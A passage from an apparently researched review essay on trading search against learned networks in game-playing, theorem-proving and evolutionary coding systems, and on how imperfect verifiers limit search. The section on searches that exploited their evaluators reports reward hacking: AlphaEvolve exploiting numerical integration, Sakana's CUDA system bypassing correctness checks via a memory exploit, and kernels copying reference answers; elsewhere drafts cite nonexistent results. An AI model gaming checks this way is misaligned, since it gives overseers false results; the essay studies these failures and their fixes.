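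Comparing ratings earned against different groups of opponents can hide a large gap. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position was rated 2,935, which was 636 points above the network. Stockfish's tournament rating was only 40 points above the network's rating against people.

Miłosz and colleagues therefore avoid the label "grandmaster", which Ruoss and colleagues use for their network. These networks' results against people come almost entirely from online blitz, where ratings are well above those for games played in person, and nobody had tested the networks at the slow time limits of classical chess. The researchers' caution about the label does not apply to comparisons within one tournament, such as Leela with and without its search.

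### Exchanging training for search

Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. Jones used Hex, which has simple rules and works on boards of any size. Two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and played every pair against each other 1,024 times.

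All of the agents trained with a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then tested selected agents on the 9-by-9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. A search of one position is just the network's own choice. He found that an agent trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation per move. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position.

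Jones had thought of computation during play as much "cheaper" than computation in training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he decided that the key difference was the size of the task. A search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up. Training is also done only once, while search is repeated in every game. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of computation and search takes 1 unit per game. Ten times as much training would use another 9,000 units and save fourteen-fifteenths of a unit per game, so it would reduce total computation after about 9,600 games.

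Jones's experiments are close to a direct test of whether trained networks make search unnecessary as computing power grows, and the results are mixed. Ten times more training computation also added about 500 Elo points, until an agent approached perfect play. Together, the two results imply that fifteen times more search adds roughly 500 points whether the network is weak or strong. Training can replace search at any given level of strength, but more search keeps helping until the player stops making mistakes. That happens quickly on small Hex boards, where Jones's best agents matched a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9-by-9, but chess and Go programs have much more room to improve.

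Jones spent most of his training computation on self-play with search, so he measured how to divide computation between search during training and search during a game. He did not test whether a network can learn without search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that AlphaZero agents also improve predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but the amount of training that replaces a given amount of search could differ in other games.

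### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays well without a programmed search might still look ahead to future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network. The version they studied has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which let them examine what it had computed about each square separately. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

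In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should need information about h4 before it can choose the knight move. To test this, the researchers changed the position slightly so that the solution no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.

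In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square of the third move (h4 in this example) lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Apart from the first move's square and the square the researchers had altered, no other square had a comparable effect.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero was enough to cut a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. A simple program that read the network's internal numbers could identify the third move's destination 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

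This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves in difficult tactical positions. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. The network was also trained on data from searches by an earlier version of Leela, so the experiment can't show whether look-ahead would develop without that data.

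Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer puzzles and found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though the signal there was weak. The count includes both sides' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. Cruz also examined 609 positions with two roughly equal plans. Disturbing the third move of one plan often made the network more likely to begin the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives. The effects varied greatly with the type of position, and one component mattered mainly when checkmate was near. Cruz acknowledges that the methods can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

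In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) confirmed the look-ahead but disputed how much it explains about the network's play. They worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped at each layer, and found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move and the final output did not. The final choice was usually a quieter move. The signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too, though somewhat weaker.

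The right move was often a sacrifice, and the researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they adjusted its internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong by playing safe. The same adjustment also made it fail some puzzles it had been solving. The preference for safe play probably helps in ordinary games, where sacrifices rarely work.

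Sandmann and colleagues then ran Leela's usual training search on the failed puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. These positions had probably never come up in training, but if they had, the search would have trained the network to choose the correct move. With enough search during play, Leela also found the solutions. At least in these positions, a programmed search uses information in the network that the network's own choice of move does not reflect.

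### When the parts have trained together

Switching off one part of a finished program measures how much the program depends on that part, not the part's share of the credit. Suppose a program scores 100 points, but only 60 without its search and 5 without its trained network. The losses are 40 and 95, which add up to 135, more than the total score, because each part depends on the other for most of its effect. For the same reason, the 2,130 Elo points AlphaGo Zero gained from search and the roughly 1,200 it gained from better network design can't be converted into percentages of its strength.

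The bare network's rating of 3,055 could underestimate what a network can do without search. Its designers chose it for a program that has to evaluate many positions per move, which favours small, fast networks. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extrapolates from Connect Four and Pentago that networks up to 100 times larger could have reached a higher rating with the same training computation, if the pattern also holds for Go.

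The same figure could also overestimate what a network can do without any help from search, because AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from billions of searches. The test can't show whether this bias is larger than the opposite one.

Retraining after each change removes only some of these problems. Silver and colleagues retrained their four network designs, but all four learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had played with the new design. The test does not show how well the old design would have done if it had learned from its own, weaker games.

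A fairer comparison would train two systems from scratch with the same total computation, one with search and one without. It would give each a network size that suited it and test both with and without search during play. Hamrick and colleagues' One-Step version of MuZero comes closest, and it reached less than half of the full system's score. But it still looked one step ahead to compute its training targets, and the researchers compared agents after equal numbers of learning steps, not equal amounts of computation. An agent that skips the search could use the saved computation for a larger network or more practice, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap that would close.

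## Experiments that vary the search around a language model

Researchers can isolate the effect of search more easily with language models than with Go networks, because they can keep a trained model fixed and change only the program around it. In most of these systems, the model never trained on results from the search, so turning the search off removes its effect completely.

"Search" around a language model can mean several things. A program can ask for many independent answers, send an answer back with error messages for revision, show the model the best earlier answers, or explore a tree of alternatives. An experiment that compares a combination of all these with a single attempt can't show which of them helped.

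### Four agents with one language model

AlphaProof Nexus provides the most informative comparison. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues described four agents that all use Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs and Lean to check them.

| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares drafts through an evolving database |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes |

Agent A is a simple loop in which the model edits a Lean file and reads the compiler's error messages after each edit. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and a new session starts from the same file. Several copies can run in parallel without sharing anything.

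Agent B can also send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a proof that the statement is false, or a report of failure. One run used AlphaProof on Erdős problem 125, open since 1996. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether, as one counts higher, the share of whole numbers that are such sums always stays above some fixed positive minimum. AlphaProof filled every gap in the draft except one. The model classified that step as too large and split it into three smaller ones. AlphaProof proved all three, which completed the proof that there is no such minimum.

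In agent C, the copies draw on a common store of drafts, as in AlphaEvolve. Evolution needs graded scores, which Lean does not give, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven drafts at a time by their plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts the rankings into Elo ratings. It chooses the next draft to work on using

score = q + 0.2 × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this draft)

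where q is the draft's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. This is AlphaGo Zero's selection formula without the network's prior, applied to whole drafts instead of moves, so the search sometimes returns to a weaker draft that it has neglected.

Agent D has both additions. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean, with up to 3,000 sessions per problem. It solved nine, including two questions from 1970. It also proved the 44 conjectures about integer sequences.

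### The simplest agent solved the same nine problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose agent D because, when they planned the project, simpler loops did poorly on competition problems. After D solved nine Erdős problems, they ran all four agents on those problems, and agent A also solved all nine.

The agents differed more in cost. On problems 125 and 138, A and B cost two to five times as much per proof as D, but on the other four problems in the main comparison, D cost about twice as much as they did. Giving the simple loop access to AlphaProof saved money on problem 125 and one other, and made little difference on the remaining four. These costs leave out about $60 per problem for AlphaProof's own computation, but including it would not change the ranking beyond the margin of error.

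A version of D with only one copy of the model drew its starting drafts from the shared database. It did worse than agent A, which continued from its last draft. The database seems to help only when it coordinates several copies working at once.

Changing the model mattered far more. Agent A solved none of the nine problems with Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 100 attempts per problem. Adding AlphaProof to the Flash version did not help. AlphaProof alone also solved none with about 64 TPU-hours of tree search per problem. That run left out the training on problem variants that AlphaProof had needed at the Olympiad, so it tested AlphaProof's search but not its strongest method.

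All these comparisons used only problems that D had already solved, which biases them in D's favour. Suppose two equally good agents each have a 50% chance of solving any of 18 problems. The first solves about nine. The second, tested only on those nine, would solve about four or five and look half as good. Agent A's perfect score is therefore stronger evidence than it would be on a neutral set of problems, although A had 100 attempts at each problem.

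Because of this selection, we also don't know how A would have done on the other 344 problems. It might have solved some that D missed, so these nine don't give its overall success rate. If a run costs $300 whether it succeeds or fails, trying all 353 problems costs about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of nine proofs. Most of that money goes to failed runs, so an agent's cost on problems known to be solvable is a poor guide to its cost when nobody knows which ones are.

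Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute A's success to better language models and the compiler's feedback, and they expect D's remaining advantage to shrink. The later results in *OEIS Open* fit that expectation, since general models overtook D on the integer-sequence conjectures. But D's savings on problems 125 and 138 are a reason not to dismiss its machinery yet, because 125 was among the hardest of the nine.

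### More search and more training in AlphaProof

AlphaProof's own results vary the amount of search while keeping the design the same. Hubert and colleagues give its success rates on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, at four levels of computation:

| Method and computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
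| Tree search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Searching 360 times longer added almost 23 percentage points in number theory but only about two in combinatorics. Training on variants of each problem then brought further gains in every subject. But the smallest training run used 100 times as much compute as the largest search, so the table can't show that training on variants beats a longer search with the same compute.

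More training also reduced the need for search. According to Hubert and colleagues, the final version of AlphaProof solved about 30 percent of the Olympiad problems with just 300 simulations, while earlier versions never solved that many even with far more simulations. Jones found that more search could make up for less training in Hex, but AlphaProof with a weak network could not find some proofs at any search budget tested. One likely reason is that its search can only try tactics that the network writes, whereas a Hex program can try every legal move.

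Even two TPU-minutes include some search, so these figures don't give the score of AlphaProof's network alone.

### What "no evolution" takes away

Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on a matrix multiplication task after removing, one at a time, the evolution of programs, the background information in prompts, and the evolution of the prompts' instructions. In other versions, AlphaEvolve could change only one function instead of the whole file, or used only a small language model. On a second task, placing as many equal spheres as possible in contact with a central one, Google DeepMind removed only evolution and background information. Each change clearly lowered the average result over three runs.

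The version without evolution gave the language model the same starting program every time. This removed the database and the islands, but it also stopped the model from building on its successes. A simple loop that keeps one program and replaces it whenever a better one appears would let the model do so without a database. Google DeepMind's result therefore shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not that AlphaEvolve needs a large, varied store of them.

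Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, separated the two. They had language models improve prompts and short Python functions by editing either the original version or the best one so far in each round. Both methods were limited to the same 8 or 12 evaluations, and neither used an archive. Editing the best version raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 percentage points across seven tasks. It did better even when the model saw only four failures per round, while the model that always edited the original got a summary of every failure.

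Most of these tasks are designed to favour accumulation. In one, the model revises a prompt for sorting customer requests into six queues. The starting prompt leaves out the queues' names, and the model can learn them only from its failures. A model that returns to the original prompt each time has to add all the names at once. Many open problems in mathematics don't break into separate lessons like this.

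Which earlier programs the model sees also matters. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) describes a test in which an AlphaEvolve-style loop picked past programs at random instead of by score. Performance collapsed, even though the prompts still listed the scores. Hiding the scores but still showing the best programs did less harm.

The best evidence that more elaborate search helps comes from *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system tested with a 30-billion-parameter model. One task was to pack 32 circles of any size into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. Only the complete system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, a simpler form of evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up. Versions that showed the model other programs as inspiration also beat AlphaEvolve, while versions that showed only a program's own ancestors did not.

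Claims that depend on such comparisons are more common than the comparisons themselves. Yang and Shi cite an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search or repeated restarts on an equal budget. The audit does not cover mathematics, where the version of AlphaEvolve without evolution is a baseline of this type.

### Evolution and simpler searches on one budget

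Comparing searches by number of evaluations can make evolutionary search look better than it is, because its prompts include earlier programs and so each new program takes more tokens. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) instead counted all tokens in the prompts and the model's output. They used ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contest problems with no known exact solution, such as planning a patrol route for a camera car. Each search received its programs' results on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. Each search could use 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, which cost about four dollars.

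| Search | How it uses the tokens | Programs tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | Writes a program, revises it on feedback, then starts afresh after six turns | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | Similar, but most later attempts start from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |
| Sequential refinement | Revises in one long chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE | Grows a tree of programs and expands the best | 47 | 1,429 |
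| Best-of-N | Writes separate programs and never revises them | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | Keeps an archive and shows the model several stored programs | 27 | 1,402 |

Xu and colleagues made their own port of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve. Independent refinement beat this port by 158 points and best-of-N by 133. In a separate batch with 50 public test cases, independent refinement also beat their port of OpenEvolve, another open version of AlphaEvolve, by about 200 points.

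The archive uses more tokens because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the system has to resend the stored programs with every request. In the ShinkaEvolve port, these extra programs filled almost half of each prompt. In an earlier batch, the port used about 24,000 tokens for each of its first 20 programs, compared with about 15,000 for FlashEvolve.

Token use explains only part of the gap. With twice the tokens, the port tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve had tested on the original token budget, and still scored 108 points lower. Each new program also improved less on the ones before it. Best-of-N tested the most programs but did not use its failures to guide later attempts.

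FlashEvolve's score was not reliably different from that of independent refinement, so carrying the best program from one attempt to the next had no clear benefit. This is consistent with Yang and Shi's result, because both searches build on earlier work within an attempt. A few rounds of revision seem to produce most of the gain on these problems.

The result depends on the model and the tasks. Xu and colleagues ran the two archive-based systems only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Gemini 3 Flash, the five other searches finished within 42 points of one another. On ten newer contests, FlashEvolve led the ShinkaEvolve port by a wide margin but led best-of-N by too little to rule out chance.

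*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reached a similar result with a very different loop. In it, a language model designs algorithms for finding short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. The program makes the model state a hypothesis, predict a result, run a test and compare the outcome with the prediction. This procedure produced an algorithm that beat a standard tool. Smith then removed parts of the procedure and compared ten versions with plain repeated sampling from the same model. Seven failed to beat sampling, and the full procedure scored lower than sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

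Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what training has already put in the weights. The strongest form of that claim is hard to reconcile with the winning version, which still revised its last attempt after testing.

A simple loop can succeed without showing much about search. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new packing records from a loop that keeps one solution method and no archive, with $27.72 spent on a language model. But the starting program had already broken all ten records before the model changed anything, and the model's 14 rounds of proposals then raised the total score by about 1 percent. The old records for those numbers of circles were evidently weak, so the experiment shows little about how elaborate a search a hard problem needs.

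### New algorithms or better settings

A system can raise its score by finding a new method or by adjusting the numbers in an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues collected full records of 121 runs to find out which happened in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). The runs used four evolutionary systems and five language models on 16 tasks in mathematics and contest programming, and each run had 100 rounds.

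Changing numerical settings was the most common type of edit, but edits that changed a program's structure had about 1.5 times the odds of raising the score, and edits that brought in an outside library had about 3.6 times the odds. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the runs.

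Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard automatic tuner and 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program evolution found by the end of the run. In one case, the task was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. Evolution reached a score of 0.521, and a tuned intermediate program scored 0.886.

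On these tasks, a tuner, which is a much simpler tool, could have made most of the late improvements. It would still have needed a program to tune, and evolution had supplied that program's structure. The finding also covers only short runs, whereas AlphaEvolve may take thousands of samples to find a change that no tuner could make.

*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in this way. The language model writes a program and marks the parts that could vary, with several options for each. An ordinary search then tries combinations of the options without calling the model again. The method needed up to 100 times fewer model calls than earlier systems and improved a known bound for the cap set problem. The search was also greatly helped by a hint in the prompt that pointed the model toward symmetry and neighbouring coordinates, so some of the progress came from human knowledge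 of where to look.

### Tree search over text

Like evolution, MCTS struggled once language models improved. In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek listed it among the unsuccessful experiments in its paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could try at each step, but this left the search stuck on mediocre answers. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value network that could judge unfinished reasoning. R1 instead learned from complete attempts, which a program scored mainly by their final answers.

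AlphaProof shows that language models as such were not the obstacle to DeepSeek's search. Lean checks every step of AlphaProof's search, but DeepSeek was working with ordinary text, and no program could check the intermediate steps.

Later tree searches often treat a whole program or draft as one node, so they don't have to judge partial answers. AB-MCTS, from 2025, chooses at each node whether to write a new program or revise an existing one. In Xu and colleagues' test, it scored one point below independent refinement under the official rules and 41 points below under a more lenient judge. About 40 percent of its nodes were new programs, and its programs had been revised less than once on average. Because the tree was so shallow, this tests branching on a small budget more than planning many steps ahead.

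### Stronger models, simpler programs

The results are mixed on how much the language model matters. Agent A in AlphaProof Nexus solved nine problems, but none when it used a smaller model, and AlphaEvolve also performed worse with a smaller model. However, Zhai and colleagues found that a model's capacity had limited impact as long as it followed instructions well, and they cite FunSearch's experiments as consistent with this. In Yang and Shi's experiments, a larger model brought no clear gain on three tasks, while building on the best version so far helped a lot.

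The model has to supply different things in these cases. In FunSearch and X-evolve, people write most of the program, and the model fills in a short function that the evaluator can score in small steps. In Yang and Shi's tasks, the missing information is arbitrary, so knowledge wouldn't help a model guess it. Agent A's model has to find the idea for a proof and write the whole proof, and Lean gives no partial credit. A weak model can take many small steps if something else defines and measures them, but searching over the model's proposals can't recover an idea the model never proposes.

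A stronger model can therefore replace machinery that compensated for weak proposals. The clearest example is the nine Erdős problems, where a plain loop matched an agent with an archive, a rating system and a specialised prover. Better models have not removed the need for a checker in the same way. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated drafts on problems that D had failed to solve. D often left the whole difficulty in one unproved step that restated the theorem, or relied on nonexistent results that it presented as known. Telling the model not to restate the theorem did not stop it. Lean marked these steps as unproved, so none of the drafts passed as a proof.

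Detailed feedback helps during the search as well as at the end. When Xu and colleagues reduced the feedback to a total score and the number of test cases passed, independent refinement fully repaired 36 percent of partly failing programs on the next turn, down from 52 percent. Final scores also fell, by 13 to 42 points across the versions they tried, but these drops were not large enough to rule out chance.

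*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the model more feedback. Between official evaluations, the model could write and run its own experiments, for example by generating new test cases for a packing program. On two tasks and with three models, the system found better programs with these experiments than without them, and it also beat OpenEvolve. It needed far fewer official evaluations, at a comparable overall cost. The archive and islands were the same in both versions, so they can't account for the difference.

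Agent A still combines a trained model with a programmed loop and a symbolic checker, so it falls outside the narrow definition of deep learning. But its programmed part is much smaller than D's and has no rule for choosing among drafts. This favours the view that networks will take over the search, rather than the view that systems will have more and more built-in machinery, at least for proofs of this difficulty.

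The equal-budget experiments support a weaker conclusion about evolution. The ShinkaEvolve port tested only 27 programs per problem, too few for several islands to develop separate approaches, and its score kept rising when Xu and colleagues doubled its budget. Yang and Shi also cite a study in which the ranking of search strategies reversed as the budget changed. A language model can usually write a decent program for a contest problem at the first attempt, so quick revision works well. An archive helps more when progress stalls for hundreds of attempts and improvement requires starting from a program worse than the current best. A budget of four dollars per problem is too small to test that.

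## What happens when the simulator or the verifier is imperfect

The rules of Go leave no doubt about who won, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. Sceptics argue that these systems work only where a program can check outcomes this exactly and with so little computation. Quanta Magazine (2018) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily because games are "a very, very unusual thing". In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford objected more narrowly that AlphaGo's algorithm might fail even in other board games, because Monte Carlo tree search had long worked unusually well in Go. AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi answered Langford's objection, but they didn't resolve Domingos's doubt because those games also have exact rules and clear results.

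In Go, both players see the whole board, the effect of each move is certain, a game ends within a few hundred moves, and a loss wastes only computation. AlphaGo Zero could therefore play 4.9 million games in three days. A laboratory that ran 100 experiments a day would need 134 years to run as many.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that AlphaEvolve has a similar limit. Its evaluator has to score every candidate automatically, which rules out tasks that need manual experiments. Google DeepMind also says that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from its language model, but this is true only as far as the evaluator is correct.

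### How a small error rate limits a search

Suppose a language model's answer to a problem is right with probability p. The verifier accepts every right answer, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

Suppose f is 0.1 percent and the verifier accepts every right answer. If p is 1 percent, a million attempts produce 10,000 right answers and 990,000 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 990 of the wrong ones, so 91 percent of the answers it accepts are right. On a harder problem, where p is 0.01 percent, a million attempts produce only 100 right answers, and the same verifier accepts about 1,000 wrong ones, so only 9 percent of the answers it accepts are right.

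More attempts don't change these shares, because the numbers of right and wrong accepted answers grow together. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system ends up with a right answer if it makes a fixed number of attempts and picks at random among those the verifier accepts. For p = 0.01 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Chance of a right answer, exact verifier | Chance of a right answer, f = 0.1% |
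|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 9.1% |

With 100 attempts, a search using the flawed verifier finds the right answer almost as often as one using the exact verifier, but it also returns a wrong answer about 9 percent of the time. By 10,000 attempts, making more attempts no longer raises its success rate. The flaw therefore does the most harm in searches like FunSearch's, which make millions of attempts at a problem the model rarely gets right.

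A verifier does less harm by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. If it rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the search takes about twice as long, but its results are just as reliable.

The formula treats attempts as independent, but an evolutionary search builds new candidates from earlier ones that scored well. This can raise p, because later candidates inherit good ideas. It can also raise f, because when a candidate gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, its descendants inherit the exploit.

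### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of an imperfect verifier on computer code. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same tasks. Language models wrote at least 200 programs per task. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the larger set to check which accepted programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers from a list. A wrong program turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

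Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than GPT-4o, then a leading model, with one attempt. The formula partly explains this, since weaker models have a lower p. But f also depends on the model. Iyengar found on three sets of coding tasks that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests, presumably because the mistakes are subtler. In Stroebl and colleagues' results, the stronger models' higher p more than offset this.

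The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where p is low. Stroebl and colleagues then weighed the harm of accepting a wrong program against the benefit of accepting a right one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even without counting the computation used. When the harm was greater still, it was sometimes best to make no attempts.

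Much of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would help a lot. Harder problems need more accurate tests. If the share of candidate answers that are correct, p, falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the share of wrong answers that pass the tests, f, has to fall from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent to keep 91 percent of accepted answers right.

### Searches that exploited their evaluators

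Georgiev and colleagues repeatedly saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" with AlphaEvolve. The first problem they tried was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Their evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points and can be very inaccurate if the function changes sharply between them. AlphaEvolve always produced highly irregular functions that exploited this weakness and got impossibly high scores. Mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed 0.411, so scores well above that were easy to recognise as false, but a false score of 0.40 would have looked like an improvement on the best known value of 0.37.

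On other problems, Georgiev and colleagues closed such gaps in advance. When they searched for a three-dimensional shape that could pass through a corridor with two bends, their evaluator counted only the parts that were certain to stay inside the corridor for the whole journey. It could miss an improvement by underestimating a shape's volume, but it couldn't credit a false one. This method gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84.

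The researchers sometimes had to narrow a problem to get an exact check. For example, when counting how many points lie on a set of lines, a computer that rounds its numbers can't reliably tell a point on a line from one very close to it. The researchers restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to slopes and intercepts that can be written as fractions, which made the check exact but excluded some possible arrangements.

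The best-known case outside mathematics of a system exploiting a flawed verifier is the AI CUDA Engineer, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI. It used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside testers failed to confirm them. In February 2025, the company admitted in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this let its kernels avoid the correctness check.

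KernelBench, the standard set of tasks for such systems, also had weaknesses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that it ran the correct reference program before the generated kernel, so a kernel could copy the reference program's answer instead of computing one. KernelBench also varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout in memory. It accepted a kernel that lacked a necessary safeguard between parallel threads.

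Sakana's researchers later measured how much such flaws had contributed, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A new version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but some kernels had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. When the researchers excluded tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times, which was still a real improvement but much smaller than the original score.

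Fixing an evaluator does not correct the results already collected with the old version. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its system with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that had passed the original tests. They rejected any kernel that exploited the test or merely called existing PyTorch code, then reviewed the next fastest.

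### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean has no comparable weakness when it checks a proof, but someone still has to write the theorem. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the word "density" was ambiguous in two of their Erdős problems, 125 and 741(i). A set's natural density is the value that the share of whole numbers up to N belonging to the set settles on as N grows. If the share keeps rising and falling without settling, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower and an upper density, which are the lowest and highest levels the share keeps approaching. A statement about natural density can therefore be true or false for reasons unrelated to the intended question.

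AlphaProof Nexus first proved both with natural density, then solved the corrected versions, which used lower density for problem 125 and upper density for 741(i). Something similar happened with a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open questions. The system solved a version about real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended statement, people wrote it in Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that it worked.

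Checking more proofs can help when a verifier makes random errors, but not when a theorem is misstated, because every valid proof then proves the wrong theorem. Misstating a theorem can also make it much easier to prove. Suppose 10 of 100 formal statements are wrong, and a system can prove half of the wrong ones but only 5 percent of the correct ones. On average, it will prove five wrong statements and 4.5 correct ones.

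Gemini translated the 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean. To catch mistranslations, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the system to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before it attempted the conjecture. This check catches many mistakes but not all, because different sequences can begin with the same terms. For example, the powers of two begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and so does the sequence that counts the most regions one can make in a circle by joining points on its edge, but the next term is 32 in the first and 31 in the second. People therefore still reviewed the statements before counting the 44 proofs as successes.

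### Learned simulators

If an exact simulator isn't available, a system can try to learn one, as MuZero does for the positions inside its search. Small errors could add up as the search looks further ahead. If each predicted step is right 99 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, a 10-step prediction is entirely right about 90 percent of the time, and a 50-step prediction about 61 percent.

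In Go, the imperfections of MuZero's learned model hardly mattered. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about a tenth of a second per move, then let it search for up to 100 times longer. Its strength kept rising, about as much as it did with the real rules. In Atari games, scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly, which the researchers attributed to a less accurate model.

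Learned models seem to have more trouble with unfamiliar situations than with deep search. In Hamrick and colleagues' tests, replacing MuZero's learned model with an exact simulator helped mainly in mazes unlike those in training.

MuZero has a safeguard that many practical tasks lack. Its learned model only guides the search, and the rules of the real game determine who wins. If the model overestimates a move, MuZero plays it, loses, and learns from the result.

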